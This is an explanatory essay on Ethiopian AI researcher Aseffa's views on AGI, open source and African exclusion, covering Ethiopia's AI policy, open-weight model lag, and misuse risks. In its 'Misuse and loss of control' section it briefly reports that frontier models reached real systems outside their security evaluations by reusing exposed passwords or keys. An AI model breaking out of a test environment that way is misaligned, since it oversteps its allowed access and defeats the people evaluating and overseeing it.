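The newest project is the Medemer University of Artificial Intelligence in Addis Ababa. In July 2026, technology executives from Ghana, Egypt and Zimbabwe praised it as a landmark, according to allAfrica's *ICT Firm Leaders Hail Ethiopia's Ai University* (2026). Three months later, Abiy still said Ethiopia "is establishing" it, and he asked Russian universities to help with teaching and research, according to allAfrica's *PM Abiy Invites Russian Institutions to Partner With Ethiopia's AI University* (2026). It is too early to judge what the university will add.

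The government has also dealt with some of Aseffa's complaints. According to *Digital Ethiopia 2030*, the strategy published by the Prime Minister's Office, reforms since 2020 have allowed banks to accept intellectual property, including software, as security for a loan. Banks still have to decide what the software is worth, however, and no count of such loans was found. GSMA says competition from a new operator, Kenya's Safaricom, cut mobile data prices by up to 70 per cent.

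Power remains a problem. According to the strategy, 63 per cent of the population has access to electricity, and 45 per cent in the countryside. GSMA still described the grid as unstable in 2025, ten years after Aseffa's developers were losing their code. Addis Fortune reports that the World Bank places Ethiopia in the lowest quarter of countries for AI readiness because of gaps in infrastructure and limited use of the technology.

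It is much less clear that private labs have benefited. GSMA calls Ethiopia's AI sector "predominantly state-driven", unlike those of Kenya and Nigeria. Government projects make up much of the available work and leave private companies little room to grow. The AI Institute says it works with more than 200 start-ups, but it also builds its own products, including language tools like those Addis AI and Hassab AI sell. iCog Labs was working with the government in 2018 but shrank while the state was spending more on AI, and Addis AI has funded itself.

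More help may be coming. In November 2026 Ethiopia launched a residency in Addis Ababa for 51 AI innovators from 12 African countries (Whitehead, 2026, *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators*). It has also enacted a law to support start-ups. In Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia’s startup proclamation* (2026), Fisseha Tegegn welcomes the law but doubts that it does enough for young people with ideas and skills but no money.

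The most promising scheme for a company like iCog Labs comes from Ethiopian Investment Holdings, which manages state-owned companies. The holding company plans to invest $10 million in start-ups that solve practical problems for eight of these companies, according to Capital Newspaper's *EIH to invest $10 Million in Startups tackling state enterprise challenges* (2026). It will buy shares in the start-ups, so it will have to value young software businesses. Aseffa said in 2018 that nobody in Ethiopia could do this. Each start-up will also get a state company as its first customer. Applications for the first group opened on 26 November 2026 and close on 7 January 2027.

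## What does he expect from AGI, and how could Africa be left out?

Aseffa wants money and training for Ethiopian programmers partly because he expects AI to change far more than farms and schools. In November 2013 he told Tsegaye that the Moon landing had been science fiction until July 1969, and that the technological singularity would become real in the same way. He said Africans "should be prepared for it" but gave no date. The comparison is weak because many other things imagined in 1960s science fiction still haven't happened.

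### Forecasts from 2018 and 2020

In May 2018, in front of the 3.2-million-year-old Lucy skeleton at the National Museum of Ethiopia, he told Undark that he didn't think "Homo sapiens-type people" would exist in 10 or 20 years. He said the biological species would slowly disappear and people would become "a fully synthetic species".

That puts the change between 2028 and 2038, at least seven years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. The earlier date is less than two years away, and people are still as biological as they were in 2018. Even 2038 looks very unlikely, because almost every child born in Addis Ababa in 2018 would have to give up a human body by age 20, in a country where many families can't afford a smartphone. Aseffa may not have meant the dates seriously, since the reporters describe him as speculating.

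Four months later, Africanews attributed to him, in its own words, a milder forecast that within 20 years robots would walk the streets alongside people and do many of the same jobs. The forecast fits badly with what he had said in May, because it assumes that ordinary people will still exist in 2038.

By 2020 he was more worried. According to *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, he thought AI would eventually equal and then surpass the human mind, and he saw a risk that people would lose control of the machines they had made. He thought it better to join with advanced AI than to compete against it. This is Lewton's paraphrase, and it gives no date.

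The forecast about machines looks much stronger now than in 2020. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models, which only their makers can run, can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

Merging with machines is a doubtful way to keep control of them. If the machine half is much more capable than the human half, it may end up making most of the decisions. A person whose memory depends on a device would also need the company that builds and maintains it, far more than smartphone owners need the makers of their phones.

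If Aseffa is right about merging, it is also the most serious thing Africans could be left out of. People who couldn't afford it would have to live and work among people far more capable than themselves. In the printed interviews, he doesn't say who would merge first or who would pay.

He has also contradicted himself about what would survive. In 2018 he told Undark that perception, memory, emotion and dreams, "everything that we value now", would be gone. In 2020 he told Lewton that he wanted religion, culture and family to remain "whether or not we exist digitally", along with whatever makes people laugh and cry. People without emotions can't laugh or cry. He could still hold both views, one as a forecast and the other as a wish, if he expected the worst and hoped to prevent it, but the wish is pointless if the loss is certain. Either he changed his mind in those two years or he never worked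 out how the two ideas fit together. Lewton, who helped to report both remarks, doesn't mention the conflict.

### Why he wants open source

Aseffa's argument about exclusion is more careful than his forecasts and doesn't depend on the dates he predicts. He told Lewton that technology is like a sword, which people can use to cut onions or to cut people. In his view, if only a few governments or companies have the knowledge, the rest of the world "will depend on them", and they will determine whether the technology does good or harm. So he wants the tools to be open source and people everywhere to learn to use them. He trusts that if people of every culture take part, "humanity's cumulative positive attitude" will prevail.

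Both parts of the remedy are necessary, because free code is of little use to people who can't program or get online, and trained programmers can do little with a tool its owner may withdraw.

His colleagues have made a similar argument. Goertzel, Tsegaye, the robot maker David Hanson and two others, but not Aseffa, wrote a petition for transparent AI, which appears on iCog Labs' *The Future*. They didn't want any small group to impose AI on everyone else, and they asked for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. That is less than Aseffa asks for, since a company can explain its model without giving it away.

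Aseffa's warning covers governments as well as companies. According to a 2017 World Wide Web Foundation report cited by Undark, Ethiopia's intelligence services were using machine intelligence to break encryption and identify dissidents from their posts. In October 2026 Abiy told a summit in Russia that African institutions "should decide how those tools use our data", according to allAfrica. Such control would reduce Ethiopia's dependence on foreign companies, but it wouldn't protect dissidents if the intelligence services made the decisions.

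### How far behind open models are

Late 2026 is a good time to test the remedy, because anyone can now download and run some very capable AI models. These models are called open-weight because their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with closed models on a common scale in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

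Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

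For a teacher in Gambela, a lag of three months, or even ten, hardly matters. By early November anyone could download a model that scored as well as the best one on sale in early September. Events have favoured Aseffa on this point, which few people would have expected when he spoke to Lewton in 2020. The lag could matter much more if AGI arrives and its first owners can use it to get further ahead, which is what he fears.

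However, few companies make these models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists ten main open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. Users everywhere thus depend on a handful of companies to keep giving their work away. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls the long-term question one of economics more than ability. Governments could also interfere, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. Ethiopians could keep using models they had already downloaded, but they might not get new ones.

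Open weights also fall short of the open source that Aseffa asked for. A programmer in Addis Ababa can use the weights to run a model and adapt it to Amharic, but she would also need the training data and code to check what it learned from or to rebuild it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did train a fully open model on public supercomputers, and released the weights, data and code. Lambert names several more fully open models, but none appears in his timeline of the main releases.

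### A laptop or a million billion dollars

Aseffa's remark that a laptop, a brain and an internet connection are enough to "do AI" comes from the same 2018 article as his joke about the "million billion dollars" that Google and China were investing. The two are consistent if by "do AI" he meant building useful things with other people's tools. If he meant building AGI, the scale of investment he joked about is a strong reason to doubt that a laptop, a brain and an internet connection are enough.

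Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has about 16 gigabytes of memory. iCog Labs' entire turnover in 2015, almost €140,000 according to Karas-Delcourt, would probably not have paid for the servers needed to run the model, and training such a model costs far more than running it.

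In 2013, Aseffa had some reason to think money would matter less than it turned out to. Goertzel told Tsegaye that year that AI could come from typing lines of code into ordinary computers, and that the trick was knowing which lines. If so, a clever team in Addis Ababa had a chance. Goertzel also believed the world would solve the problem within the decade. But the leading models of 2026 came from companies that could pay for enormous computing power, and Goertzel's approach has produced nothing comparable.

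Small models suit Aseffa's laptop much better. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. This is close to what Aseffa wanted for Gambela, and it doesn't require anyone in Africa to build AGI.

### Misuse and loss of control

Openness reduces dependence because a user can keep a copy of the model, and it spreads power because rivals can build on the same work. It does much less to reduce the other dangers Aseffa mentioned in 2020, when he said such tools could "easily" eliminate everything humanity values.

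His trust in people's "cumulative positive attitude" is most justified where results depend on what most people do. A thousand well-meaning programmers will produce more useful apps than ten criminals will produce harmful ones. But one criminal can break into a hospital's computers no matter how many decent people have the same software.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers use software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the spread of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access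 to AI models over the internet, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop misuse either. But it does let a company cut off an attacker it has identified, which no one can do once the weights are public.

The NCSC adds that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This is less reassuring for a small Ethiopian company with no security staff than for a British bank. But it supports the other half of Aseffa's remedy, teaching people how computers work, because people who know this can fix the weaknesses. Teaching probably does more against misuse than open code does.

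Loss of control is a separate problem from who owns the weights. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their tests during security evaluations. Most got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An open model could do the same. Openness lets independent researchers look for dangerous behaviour that the maker missed, but if they find it after release, the maker can't recall the copies, so the case for openness weakens as models become more capable. Aseffa wants open tools and fears losing control of them, but he has not said what should happen if a model is too dangerous to publish.

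### Other African views of AGI

Goertzel and Dessie are less worried than Aseffa was in 2020. In 2025 they treated existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, as a worry of rich societies. But an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI would threaten poor countries too, and the disease would probably do more harm in a country with few hospitals. These dangers understandably seem remote to a family without clean water.

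Other people working on AI in Africa take such dangers seriously. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) summarises a webinar on AI safety. In one example, work by Mino Health AI Labs showed that somebody could use an AI system trained on biological data to design new and highly toxic agents. The speakers wanted developers to look for such uses before release, because reacting afterwards might be too late. They also thought that African countries without safety standards could lose access to global markets. Aseffa has not mentioned that kind of exclusion in any interview found.

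In an undated article, the Global Center on AI Governance questions whether Africans should want AGI at all. It argues that companies have built AI around a Western idea of intelligence as abstract reasoning and productivity. In Zambia, by contrast, people count social responsibility as part of intelligence. A machine could therefore exceed the Western standard and still seem unintelligent to many Africans. The Center also objects to the water and energy that large models use.

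The article is less convincing where it treats AGI as mainly a product of imagination and talk, since AI that can do a day's skilled work is real whatever it is called. The concern it raises about values is close to Aseffa's wish that family, religion and culture survive. He hopes Africans can protect them by helping to build AI, but according to the article, the companies' goal probably leaves no room for such values.

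Both the article and the sociologist Adio Dinika present Africa as part of the AI industry. At a seminar that Moutault (2026) describes in *What in the World is AI?*, Dinika said that eastern Africa isn't waiting outside the door to be let in. People there already label data and check harmful content for AI companies, work that often seriously harms their mental health, and he called ChatGPT "made in Africa". In IGF's *Pathways to equitable and safe development of AGI* (2022), a session at a United Nations forum on the internet, the policy researcher Oarabile Mudongo said that Africa plays a central part in the AI supply chain yet has become almost a consumer and testing ground for the technology. Despite its title, the session was mostly about regulating existing AI.

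Amanuel Kebede, another speaker at the 2026 seminar, criticised the Ethiopian state for presenting AI as an inevitable transformation, because people then stop discussing alternatives. The same criticism applies to Aseffa, who, according to Lewton, regards merging with machines as inevitable. If the merger were inevitable, Africans could prepare for it but would have no say in whether it happened.

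Dinika's argument changes what being "left out" means, because the data workers are part of the industry but have little say over their pay or over what companies build with their work. His evidence supports Aseffa's warning about concentrated power but gives less support to Aseffa's remedy. A woman who labels violent images may find a better job if she learns to program, but the company will hire somebody else on the same terms unless workers or governments can make it pay more.
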